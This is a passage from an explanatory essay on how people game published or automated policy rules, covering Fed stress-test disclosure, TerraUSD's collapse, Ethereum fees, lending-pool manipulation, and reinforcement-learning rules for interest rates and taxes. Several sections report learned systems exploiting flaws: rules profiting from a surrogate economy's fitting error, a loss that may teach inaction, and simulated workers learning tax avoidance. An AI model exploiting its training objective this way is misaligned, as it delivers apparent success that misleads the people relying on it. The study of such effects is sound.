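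Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, pointed out that it did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital. He also expected capital requirements to ratchet down, since banks would object to every assumption that raised them and keep quiet about those that lowered them. New credit, market and operational-risk models in the same package would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, a new revenue model would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He added that the Fed could not take back the disclosure if it turned out badly, which is a good reason to try partial disclosure first.

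Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, ran a stress test whose full details were public. The companies kept passing until the government had to take them over. While the Fed was preparing its 2019 changes, one commenter blamed full disclosure for making that test useless. The Fed's 2025 proposal instead cited a study of the episode as an example of a model becoming outdated. An outdated model is the better explanation, because the regulator left the model's estimates unchanged while the mortgage market changed. But disclosure could help make a model outdated if every update has to go through a public process.

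That process has already delayed updates to the banks' buffers. In February 2026 the Fed froze them until 2027 while it considered the comments, and ran that year's test mostly with the 2025 models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this left the buffers at outdated levels. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. The Fed will take comments on scenarios and important model changes every year, and from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

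Averaging results over two years makes requirements steadier but doesn't make gaming less profitable. A bank that makes its result look 1 point better gains half a point this year and half a point next year, instead of the whole point at once. Nobody can yet measure how much gaming the published models will cause, because buffers were frozen in 2026 and banks had little to gain from it.

### Secrecy, chance and better measures

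Secrecy protects a formula only while it lasts, and in Colombia it seems to have worked until officials received the formula. Banks see their own stress test results every year and can try to work out the formula from them. Secrecy also leaves room for manipulation that doesn't require knowing the formula. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in 2020 that banks facing the test raised their capital ratios in the quarter when it started and let them fall back afterwards, since they knew the date even if they didn't know the models.

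Hiding a rule can also make its decisions worse. In the aid example with a cut-off of 20, a deserving household at 35 that doesn't know the cut-off may leave its score unchanged and lose the aid. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) found that releasing part of a rule can improve its accuracy for this reason, even though it makes manipulation easier. Similarly, in Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams's model of bank stress tests, revealing the test leads to gaming, but keeping it secret can make banks avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing, so partial disclosure is sometimes best.

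Randomisation lets a designer publish the rule and still keep people from knowing exactly what to alter. Suppose an agency has four measures of need, each costing $40 to fake, and the aid is worth $100. If everyone knows which measure counts, faking it earns $60. If the agency picks one of the four at random after households have reported, faking one measure costs $40 for a one-in-four chance at $100, and faking all four costs $160, so neither is profitable. The Fed already does something like this with trading losses, which it calculates from banks' positions on a date that changes each year, and it proposed widening the range of possible dates. Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks a year, and the one with the larger loss will count.

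The drawback is that equally poor households can get different decisions depending on which measure is drawn, and each decision uses only one of the agency's four measures. The banks complained about this kind of unpredictability.

Random audits are fairer in this respect, since an honest household has little to fear from one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues for adding audit risk to the standard model. Suppose faking still costs $40 for $100 of aid, and a household caught by an audit loses the aid and pays a $200 fine. At an audit rate of q, faking brings in 100 − 300q dollars on average before the $40 cost, so auditing one household in five removes the profit. Without the fine, the agency would have to audit three in five. But audits work only against false statements, so they would not stop a bank from actually holding the loans that the models treat favourably.

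For that kind of gaming, the designer needs measures that still track the thing of interest when people try to alter them, such as independent reports. A large audit experiment in Denmark, which Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, found almost no tax evasion on income that employers and banks reported to the government, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves. In the stress-test reforms, however, the proposed revenue model relied on the banking industry's own estimates of fee income and expenses, and Barr expected this to make the estimates more optimistic over time. The Fed has since asked for comments on a better way to model fee income.

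Warsh's hope of guiding policy with live company data also depends on which data the Fed uses. A retailer would hurt itself by faking the sales records it uses to order stock, so those records are hard to game. Figures it compiles only for the Fed would be much easier to fake.

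## What happened where software already runs monetary rules?

Officials run the Fed's stress test once a year and can freeze the buffers it sets. Some cryptocurrency systems apply their rules every few seconds without needing anyone's approval. These systems run on blockchains, which are public transaction records that many computers maintain together and that can also store programs. The programs can lend money or change fees as soon as their conditions are met.

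These systems resemble a national economy in that people hold the coins as money, deposit them for interest, borrow them, and adjust when a rule changes. A coin meant to stay at $1 is also much like a currency with a fixed exchange rate, because people who doubt it want to sell before everyone else does. But few people earn wages or pay taxes in these coins, so there are no jobs or grocery prices for the rules to steer. Users can withdraw all their money in minutes, with no deposit insurance to reassure them and no central bank to lend in a panic. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how traders react to an automated rule than to how households would. People are also still involved, since companies and holders of voting tokens choose the numbers in the programs.

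### TerraUSD

TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price, in this case $1. Terraform Labs, the company behind it, also issued LUNA, a coin whose price could move freely. A program let anyone swap 1 UST for $1 worth of new LUNA, or $1 worth of LUNA for 1 new UST, and destroyed the coins they handed in.

If UST slips to $0.98, a trader can buy a million UST for $980,000, swap them for $1 million of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep $20,000. The purchase pushes up the price of UST, and the swap removes a million UST from circulation. If UST rises to $1.02, the reverse trade is profitable.

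The trader's profit depends on somebody buying the new LUNA. The table shows what happens when holders redeem $1 billion of UST, assuming the total value of LUNA stays the same.

| Total value of LUNA | Increase in the number of LUNA | Fall in the price of LUNA |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 2.5% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 9% |
| $2 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $0.5 billion | 200% | 67% |

At its peak, LUNA was worth over $40 billion, and redeeming $1 billion of UST would hardly have mattered. With LUNA worth $2 billion, the redeemers would get only about 67 cents per UST, because LUNA's price would fall by a third as they sold their new coins. LUNA holders who expect this sell first, which lowers LUNA's total value, so redeeming the next billion creates even more coins. Liu, Makarov and Schoar, in *Anatomy of a Run*, point out that fully rational investors would already have allowed for the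 outstanding UST when they priced LUNA; many traders evidently had not.

Most of the demand for UST came from Anchor, a lending platform on the same blockchain. Anchor paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while similar platforms paid 2% to 3% on other stablecoins in early 2022. Borrowers' interest covered only part of this, and by April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. After subsidies, borrowers always paid a lower rate than depositors earned, so they put between 20% and 60% of the loans straight back into Anchor. By May, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence.

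In May 2021 UST fell below 92 cents, then returned to $1 after a trading firm bought UST under a secret agreement with Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, according to US prosecutors in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (2025). Kwon credited the program for the recovery. Because of the hidden rescue, the episode did not show how well the swap rule could restore the price by itself. By May 2022 the UST market was about nine times larger, and Kwon could not arrange a rescue on that scale. He pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 15-year prison sentence in December 2025.

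On 7 May 2022 two large accounts withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor, and other large holders followed. LUNA had been falling along with other cryptocurrencies, and on the evening of 9 May its total value dropped to that of the outstanding UST. UST fell to $0.75 at about the same time. Terraform and a foundation it had set up spent about $2.5 billion trying to support UST's price. Between 11 and 13 May the supply of LUNA rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and by the end of 13 May UST was below $0.20 and LUNA was almost worthless.

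*Stablecoins* (2025), a survey, attributes the collapse to an attack involving a large sell-off and to the creation of too much LUNA. Liu and colleagues traced the transactions and concluded that manipulation by a single trader was unlikely. Their account is more convincing, since depositors were already leaving Anchor faster in April and many large holders left separately. They found that the public ledger sped up the run because investors could watch one another leave, but they don't claim that the run was inevitable.

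Everyone could see the same ledger, but accounts with more than $10 million lost 26% on average, while those with less than $1,000 lost 76%. The smallest accounts were still adding deposits until 10 May. Uhlig (2022), in *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, found that most UST holders waited until a suspension of the swap looked quite likely. A model in which everyone understands the rule equally well would miss these differences.

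The swap also had a defence against manipulation that made it more expensive to use during the run. Terraform's program took LUNA's price from outside exchanges every 30 seconds. If a trader could push that price down 10% by spending $1 million, swap UST for the cheaper LUNA, and wait for the price to recover, they would profit on any swap above about $10 million. The program therefore charged higher fees once the day's swaps passed a limit, which was $293 million in 2022, or under 2% of the outstanding UST. During the run the fee rose along with the discount on UST. Of the roughly 12 billion UST in Anchor, at most 700 million went through the swap, and depositors sold most of the rest on exchanges. Without the limit, the swap would have supported UST more, but it would also have created LUNA faster.

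Joshi (2025), in *Arbitrage Effectiveness and Stablecoin Run*, measured how much of any gap between UST's price and $1 carried over from one observation to the next, much as economists measure inflation persistence. The figure was about 0.6 until 6 May and jumped to 1 around noon on 7 May, two days before the price collapsed. Traders could still make a profit on paper, but LUNA was losing value while they waited to sell it. On Binance, the largest exchange for UST, buy orders shrank from $6.4 million to $3.7 million while sell orders grew from $6.6 million to $10.7 million. An alarm based on the persistence figure would have gone off while UST was still close to $1, though we can't tell from one collapse how often it would give false alarms.

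### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, has limited room for transactions. Until August 2021 users bid for space and paid whatever they bid. An upgrade known as EIP-1559 then introduced a base fee, which a formula resets after every block, or batch of transactions:

next fee = current fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target)/target)

Gas measures computing work. At launch the target was 15 million units per block and the maximum was 30 million, so the fee could rise or fall by at most 12.5% per block. A full block would raise a fee of 40 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of a unit of Ethereum's currency) to 45, and an empty block would lower it to 35. Six full blocks in a row took about 80 seconds and would double the fee.

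A user states the most she will pay and a small tip for whoever produces the block. If her limit is 60, the base fee is 40 and the tip is 2, she pays 42. A limit of 50 would save her nothing, and her transaction would be left out of the block if the base fee rose to 55. Under the old auction she would have paid her full bid of 60, so she would have had to guess the lowest bid that would be accepted.

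A single user can do little to lower Ethereum's base fee. A simple payment uses 21,000 units of gas, and holding it back lowers the next block's base fee by less than 0.02%. The user also has little to gain from a private deal with the block's producer, because the system destroys the base fee and the producer can't refund it. Roughgarden (2020) proved in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* that following the rules is the best strategy for producers who care only about the current block, and typically for users too.

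During a sudden rush, users still compete through tips, as in the old auction, until the base fee catches up. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a rush in which the average price jumped from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. A base fee starting at 41 gwei would need about 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to reach that level.

They also found that blocks swung between nearly empty and completely full even when demand was steady and the fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, though average use stayed close to the target. For example, suppose most users will pay up to 42 gwei. At a fee of 40 they fill the block, so the fee rises to 45 and none of them buys. It then falls to 39.4 and they fill the block again. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) had shown before the launch that the size of the step decides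 whether the fee settles or becomes chaotic, just as the strength of people's reactions does when a system refits its rule. Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed steps that are small in calm periods and grow during a rush, which worked better in their simulations.

*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the weeks before and after the change. Fees stayed about the same, as the reform's supporters had expected, but the typical wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds. Bigger blocks during busy moments may explain part of that drop. Users who adopted the new style of bidding paid a median of 45 gwei, compared with 54 for those who kept the old one, perhaps partly because early adopters were more skilled.

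A large block producer has more influence than a user. Suppose the base fee is 50 and the tip is 2. A producer that leaves a block empty gives up the tips but lowers the next base fee by 6.25. If it also produces the next block, users can add most of that saving to their tips, so it might collect 7.25 per unit instead of 2. This is worthwhile if its chance of producing the next block is above 2/7.25, or 28%. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) derives this condition and finds that a 20% share can be enough. One entity already had more than 30%. The result comes from a model with steady demand, and the paper does not report a real attack. A group of small producers would find it harder to keep the fee down, because each would profit by filling its own block (*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, 2021).

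### Lending platforms

Lending platforms such as Aave and Compound pool deposits and set interest rates from utilisation, the share of the pool that borrowers have taken. Rates rise with utilisation, which attracts deposits and discourages loans. Anchor's borrowing rate was 2% plus 42% times utilisation. With half the pool on loan, borrowers paid 23%, and depositors would have earned 11.5% if they had received all the interest. But Anchor's deposit rate did not rise with utilisation, because Terraform had fixed it separately.

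A large lender can exploit such a curve by withdrawing part of her deposit. Suppose she supplies $60 of a $100 pool that uses Anchor's formula, and borrowers have taken $50. She earns $6.90 a year. If she withdraws $20 and the borrowers stay, utilisation rises from 50% to 62.5% and she earns $7.06 a year on the remaining $40, with $20 free to invest elsewhere.

The largest platforms change their interest-rate curves only about once a quarter, by vote, according to *Split the Yield, Share the Risk* (2025). *Fair Interest Rates Are Impossible for Lending Pools* (2024) reports that Compound was paying the risk firm Gauntlet $2 million a year to help set its rates. Some designers have instead proposed programs that raise the whole curve while utilisation is above a target and lower it while utilisation is below it.

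*Attacks on Dynamic DeFi Interest Rate Curves* (Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni, 2023) showed how users can manipulate such a program. In a simplified version, a pool has $100 of deposits, a target utilisation of 80%, and $80 of loans at 4%. A large depositor briefly borrows another $15, and the program responds by raising the curve. When she repays, utilisation returns to exactly 80%, so the program leaves the curve at its new level. The other borrowers might now pay 6.4%, and she receives a share of that interest. Under a fixed curve, the rate would have returned to 4%.

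The trick fails if the higher rate drives borrowers away, because utilisation then drops below the target and the curve comes down. But Chitra and colleagues note that many users of these platforms don't react to rates at all. They suggest averaging utilisation over time, or making users keep their money in place for a minimum period, which leaves more of it idle. *AgileRate* (2024) proposes an adaptive rule with a proven limit on how far a strategic user can move the rate. The limit is wider for users with a larger share of the pool. Morpho, a platform that has used a self-adjusting curve since 2024, limits manipulation by adjusting the curve slowly. To double a pool's base rate, someone would have to keep the pool fully on loan for about five days and pay about four times the base rate in the meantime.

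Manipulating the price feed can bring in far more money. Because borrowers are anonymous, they must pledge coins worth more than their loans, and the software values those coins at market prices. In October 2022 a trader targeted Mango Markets, a platform whose coin was so thinly traded that its price was cheap to move. He drove the price up more than tenfold in under an hour, then withdrew about $110 million against futures positions that the software, correctly following its rule, valued at the inflated price.

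Researchers have since tried replacing the curve with a learning agent. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) describes one for Aave that adjusts the interest rate using measures such as utilisation volatility and recent rate changes. Its reward balances the efficient use of deposits, borrowers' costs and lenders' returns, and penalises sudden changes. The reward does not distinguish a real rise in demand from a large depositor's brief loan. The penalty on sudden changes would slow a manipulator down, but it would also make the agent slower to undo a rate that someone had pushed up.

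### What separated survival from failure

In all three cases the programs ran as written, so faulty execution doesn't explain why Terra failed. The main difference is what happens when people leave. If users leave Ethereum, the base fee falls, which makes it cheaper to return. If depositors leave a lending pool, the rate rises, which attracts new deposits and encourages borrowers to repay. When holders left UST, the swap created more LUNA and made UST less safe to hold. The Taylor principle similarly requires central banks to raise interest rates enough to push back against inflation.

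Limiting how fast a rule acts was not enough. Ethereum capped its fee changes and Terra discouraged large swaps, but when a rule's response makes a run worse, limiting that response only slows the run. Backing that doesn't depend on confidence in the system matters more. Loans on Aave and Compound are backed mainly by coins that people value for other reasons, while LUNA was worth little without Terra. Even in a well-backed pool, once borrowers have taken everything, depositors cannot withdraw until somebody repays or adds money.

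The cost of moving the rule's input also matters. Anyone who fills Ethereum blocks to raise the base fee pays a fee that grows by 12.5% with each full block, and can't get that money back. The Mango trader spent much less pushing up the price of an obscure coin than they could borrow against it.

Terra's fraud and subsidies make it harder to blame its collapse on the swap rule alone. But Iron Finance, an earlier stablecoin that also relied on a sister coin, collapsed in what *Stablecoins* compares to a bank run, so the design was probably fragile even without fraud or subsidies.

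## How good are AI systems trained on past data at setting interest rates?

Researchers have trained AI systems to find their own rules for setting a country's interest rates. These systems usually beat the Taylor rule in the simulated economies they were trained in, but their lead is often small and can disappear in a different simulation.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. This takes many attempts. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but a central bank makes only a few decisions a year and cannot take back a bad one. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model, called a surrogate economy, to past data and let the program practise on it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is brittle and that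 its successes depend on accurate simulators.

### A rule learned from 80 quarters

The main study is *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank. It builds two surrogate economies from 80 quarters of US data, covering the third quarter of 1987 to the second quarter of 2007. Each has one equation for inflation and one for the output gap, based on recent values of both and of the interest rate. The first surrogate uses linear equations. The second uses two small neural networks with 52 adjustable numbers in total, and fits the data with an average squared error about a quarter lower.

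In each practice run, the program saw inflation and the output gap and set an interest rate of zero or more. The surrogate then calculated the next quarter. The program's reward was the negative of

loss = 0.5(p − 2)² + 0.5y²

where p is inflation and y is the output gap. A run lasted up to 50 quarters, and each training session had 500 runs. To compare the finished rules with others, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed 1987 to 2007 in each surrogate with the same shocks but a different rule setting the interest rate.

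| Rule | Loss in the linear surrogate | Loss in the neural-network surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Taylor rule with double the weight on excess inflation | 1.93 | 4.41 |
| Taylor rule with double the weight on the output gap | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned linear rule | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned nonlinear rule | – | 1.04 |

The paper's headline result for its linear rules is a loss more than 35% lower than that of the Fed's actual decisions in the neural-network surrogate. In the same surrogate, the best learned linear rule has a loss 84% below the Taylor rule's, but only 9% below that of the Taylor rule with double the weight on the output gap. In the linear surrogate, the best learned rule improves on the Fed by just 6%.

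In the neural-network surrogate, almost 90% of the best linear rule's improvement on the Fed comes from smaller output gaps. The replay measures those gaps with estimates revised years later, which the Fed did not have when it set rates. The learned rule is given the exact gap, so the comparison is biased in its favour. Orphanides found that errors in estimates of the output gap could explain much of the inflation of the 1970s.

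The Taylor rule scores very poorly because, in the neural-network surrogate, raising the interest rate when output is below potential raises inflation. The rule sets a fairly high rate in the slump of the early 1990s, which raises inflation in the surrogate. Higher inflation then pushes output down further, and inflation and output drift apart. Hinterlang and Tänzer found the pattern surprising and suggested that it may come from the 1990s, when inflation fell as the economy recovered, partly because computers were getting cheaper. If that is right, the network has been fitted to a coincidence as if it were an effect of policy, and some of the learned rules' lead comes from exploiting that error.

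The two surrogates were fitted to the same 80 quarters, but they also led to very different rules. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above potential, the Taylor rule prescribes an interest rate of 7.5%. The best linear rule from the neural-network surrogate prescribes 7.0%, and the best one from the linear surrogate prescribes 11.7%. When inflation is above target, the nonlinear rule with the lowest loss of all sets a lower rate if output is above potential than if output is at potential. Hinterlang and Tänzer suspect that the program may never have encountered above-target inflation and above-potential output together in practice.

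### What happens when people notice the rule

When a new rule replaces the old one in a surrogate, both equations keep their coefficients, so the surrogate cannot represent people noticing that policy has changed. Inflation carries over from one quarter to the next as it did under the Fed of 1987 to 2007, and spending responds to a given interest rate as it did then.

Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the Lucas critique applies, but argue that the effect should be small because they only compare rules within a period when the Fed was already targeting inflation in practice. Rudebusch's simulations, described earlier, support this for moderate changes. However, the best rule from the linear surrogate raises the interest rate by 2.54 points for each point of inflation, against 1.5 in the Taylor rule. That difference is larger than the one Rudebusch took from Taylor's estimates. Leeper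 and Zha also found that people are most likely to notice a permanent change of that size.

Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear rules in eleven published macroeconomic models, measuring how much inflation and the output gap varied under each rule relative to the Taylor rule. In nearly all of these models, people look ahead and know which rule the central bank follows, so they react when it changes.

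In these models, the linear rule that did best in the neural-network surrogate did 11% worse than the Taylor rule. A version that also uses last quarter's inflation and output gap did 19% better than the Taylor rule, and a similar version from the linear surrogate did 21% better. But doubling the Taylor rule's weight on excess inflation made it 15% better without any training. If the interest rate's variability also counts, this modified Taylor rule beats all but one of the learned rules.

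The eleven-model test answers part of the Lucas critique by showing that some of the learned rules still work when people in a model understand them and adjust. It doesn't confirm the 35% improvement, because it doesn't include the Fed's actual decisions. It also leaves out the nonlinear rules, which had the lowest losses, and the limit that stops interest rates from falling below zero. The models also have fixed parts. Many treat indexation as a constant, for example, but Benati found that it largely disappeared in countries that adopted inflation targets.

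### Newer simulations

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine learning methods in a linear model of the economy fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. At each step, a method could raise the interest rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it unchanged, and some versions could also move it by a full point. The simplest method, which sorts economic conditions into 1,512 boxes and keeps a running score for each action in each box, did best. Its average total reward over simulated periods of up to 20 years was −615, compared with −683 for the Taylor rule (closer to zero is better).

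Results varied widely between simulated periods, with a standard deviation of 310 for the simplest method and 502 for the Taylor rule. With 100 to 200 simulated periods for each, the gap between the two averages is only about 1.1 to 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Never changing the interest rate scored −715, only 5% worse than the Taylor rule. In a real economy this would be dangerous, because it violates the Taylor principle. The surrogate is fitted to decades when people could usually expect the Fed to respond eventually. Its coefficients probably include the calming effect of that expectation, and they don't change even when the simulated central bank never responds.

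*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025), a preliminary draft, lets expectations vary a little more. People in its simulated economy expect a mixture of the 2% target and last quarter's inflation. They give last quarter's figure a weight of 77% when inflation is above 2% and much less when it is below. But the formula for the weight stays the same whatever rule the central bank follows, and Flak explicitly leaves the Lucas critique for later work.

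In a simplified version of the economy, where the best possible rule can be calculated exactly, Flak's program had a typical miss on inflation within 0.2% of the best achievable after 10 million practice quarters. In the full economy, its loss was 11% lower than the Taylor rule's, even though the Taylor rule used the true natural rate of interest, which the program could not observe. The lead shrank to about 6% against a Taylor rule with coefficients tuned to the simulation.

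The learned rule's advantage depends mainly on the bend in how people form expectations. When Flak replaced the bend with a straight line, the program only tied with the ordinary Taylor rule, and a tuned Taylor rule would have beaten it easily. When Flak assumed a stronger bend, the program's loss was 49% lower. Half a century of data hardly helps to choose between these economies, because the best-fitting bend reduces the squared errors in predicting people's expectations by only about 1% compared with the straight line.

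In a first trial with FRB/US, the large model that Fed staff use, Flak's loss was 5% lower than the Taylor rule's, but its interest rates were more volatile. People in that version of the model also forecast from fixed statistical relationships.

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) moves the training into structural models. It describes an experiment in which a small language model makes policy in six of these models. At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a measure of how economic news has changed, chooses a policy tool and how far to move it, and gets back the simulated result. The paper's tables for the trained model are still blank, so nobody can yet tell whether the method works.

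Dubey and colleagues chose interest rate cuts by hand and tested them in a simulated recession. A small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. The loss covers only a short period, and the benefits of a cut arrive later. A program trained to minimize this loss could learn that doing nothing is safest, so Dubey and colleagues plan to test longer periods and other ways of scoring.

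Their design also leaves part of the Lucas critique unanswered. Each action enters the structural model as a policy shock that fades over time. People in the structural model therefore treat it as a departure from the existing rule, however often the language model repeats it. A test of a new rule would have to let them learn that the rule had changed.

### Systems that predict the Fed

Some AI systems with impressive accuracy figures predict what the Fed's committee will decide, which is a different task from setting rates. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to play an analyst, an economist and three committee members, who debate and vote. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. Always predicting no change would have been right for nine of them.

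The agents' inputs included the odds of a rate change implied by futures markets and the committee members' own published projections for interest rates. The market odds alone would probably have predicted most of these decisions correctly. The language model's training text may also have included reports of some of the decisions. Hou and colleagues discuss this risk and argue that the agents' reasoning about current data explains the result, but 16 meetings are too few to show whether they are right.

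*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) describes a harder test without market odds. It uses 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the Fed's decision differed from the ones before and after it. Seven LLM agents, with views ranging from strongly in favour of rate rises to strongly in favour of cuts, read the Fed's survey of regional conditions, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two decisions. After debating, they predicted the decision correctly at 31 of the 60 meetings, while always predicting no change would have been right at 30. The agents never confused a rise with a cut, but they predicted only 4 of the 15 cuts.

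Even an AI that perfectly predicted the Fed's decisions would only show that it can copy the Fed. In December 2021, it would have kept rates near zero, as the Fed did, when the Taylor rule prescribed about 7%. Its training data also contain no information about how the economy would behave under a policy that the committee has never followed. If the AI set rates, it would also create the circularity that Bernanke and Woodford described, because traders would be trying to predict a system that uses their prices as inputs.

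The rates Flak's program recommended for 1965 to 2020, based on data available at the time, had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's actual rates, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule, even though the program was not trained to copy anyone. The correlation fell below the Taylor rule's when Flak used estimates of the output gap that looked different from those in the simulation. Similarity to the Fed is a weak test for a system that is supposed to improve on it.

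### Can machine learning replace the committee?

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who uses machine learning in his own research, argued before most of this work was done that machine learning could not replace the Fed's committee. His 2020 paper, *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, cites a shortage of data and the Lucas critique. It also argues that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered across society, mainly as an objection to replacing markets.

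He compared the 292 quarters of reliable US data from 1947 to 2019 with a rule of thumb that a complex neural network needs about 10 million examples, or perhaps 100,000 with careful design. Old data also become less useful as the economy changes, so he did not expect economists to know radically more about the whole economy by 2050. By the third quarter of 2026 there were still only 319 quarters of data, including the extreme ones from the pandemic.

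The rule of thumb overstates how much data these networks need. Hinterlang and Tänzer's networks needed only 80 quarters' worth because they were tiny. A program can also generate its own practice data, as Flak's did to get its 10 million examples. Fernández-Villaverde allowed for this exception, citing AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself.

But AlphaZero practised with the exact rules of chess. Flak's 10 million simulated quarters all come from a few equations estimated on 223 real ones, and more practice cannot correct a mistake in those equations. The shortage of data therefore still limits how good the simulator can be. With Hinterlang and Tänzer's two surrogates, for example, the same 80 quarters lead to a rate of 7.0% or 11.7%, depending on the form of the equations.

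Fernández-Villaverde's second argument was that machine learning fits reduced-form relationships, so a policy change makes past data useless unless the researcher has a structural model. "Useless" is too strong, given Rudebusch's results for moderate rule changes and McKay and Wolf's method of predicting from past surprises. But the warning applies to the surrogate models of Hinterlang and Tänzer and of Wang and colleagues, and to Flak's simulation, because people in them don't respond to the rule itself.

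He also accepted that machine learning could help to estimate structural models, and researchers have begun to use it this way and within the models themselves. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, proposes using reinforcement learning to represent people who are not perfectly rational. Combining that with a central bank that also learns would let the simulated public adapt while the rule is still being trained.

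## Can simulated people who learn predict how real people will react?

So far, simulated people who learn have predicted real reactions to policy only roughly. In most of the interest-rate simulations described above, people behave the same way whatever rule the central bank follows. In an adaptive simulator, the simulated people learn and respond to the policy, so a planner (a program that sets the policy) can try out a tax and score the result after they adjust.

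This makes training a two-level problem. At the lower level, each simulated person looks for the behaviour that suits them best under the current policy. At the upper level, the planner looks for the policy that gives the best result after people have adapted to it. Both usually learn by trial and error, and whenever one changes, the best choice for the other changes too.

In the earlier tax example, b measured how strongly people react to the tax. Its true value was 100, and the best rate was 25%. A planner that practised on simulated people with the right b would find 25% without trying any rates on real people. The table shows what happens when the simulated people have the wrong b.

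| b of the simulated people | Rate the planner chooses | Score in the simulator | Score with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 100 (correct) | 25% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 16.7% | 8.3 | 11.1 |

A simulator that models people's reaction at half or twice its true size is much better than one that models no reaction. But policies score highest when the simulator is most wrong, so a high score is no evidence that a policy would work.

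### The AI Economist

The best-known adaptive simulator comes from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), a paper by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard. In its small game world, four simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learns to maximise a score that rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with effort.

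A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the revenue is shared equally. The planner can see what workers earn and own, but not their skills or how much they dislike effort.

Its goal is to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number and 0 when one worker has them all. If taxes raise equality from 0.5 to 0.7 and cut the total from 100 coins to 90, the product rises from 50 to 63.

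The workers first learned to play without taxes. The researchers then introduced taxes gradually, raising the highest permitted rate from 10% to 100%, because workers who faced random high taxes too early had trouble learning that effort can be worthwhile. The low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

The planner's score was 16% above that of the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Compared with no taxes at all, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. The Saez formula sets the tax rate on each extra dollar at a given income:

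rate = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a is larger when few people earn much more than that income. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, the tax rate is 31% when the elasticity is 0.87 and 12% when it is 3.

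Those two elasticities come from the simulation in a revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). The usual regression of incomes on tax rates gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. Much of the difference arises because workers affect one another's incomes. When the top builder pays more tax, she buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers earn less although their own tax rates haven't changed.

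When the Saez formula used the best elasticity, the planner's lead was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten, so part of the original 16% lead may have come from a poorly measured elasticity. In a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's, which is good evidence that the training method works.

The simulated workers also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. This worked because both the planner's taxes and the Saez formula had lower rates on some higher ranges of income. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 and then nothing pays 50. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and the planner kept its lead despite it.

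### The test with real people

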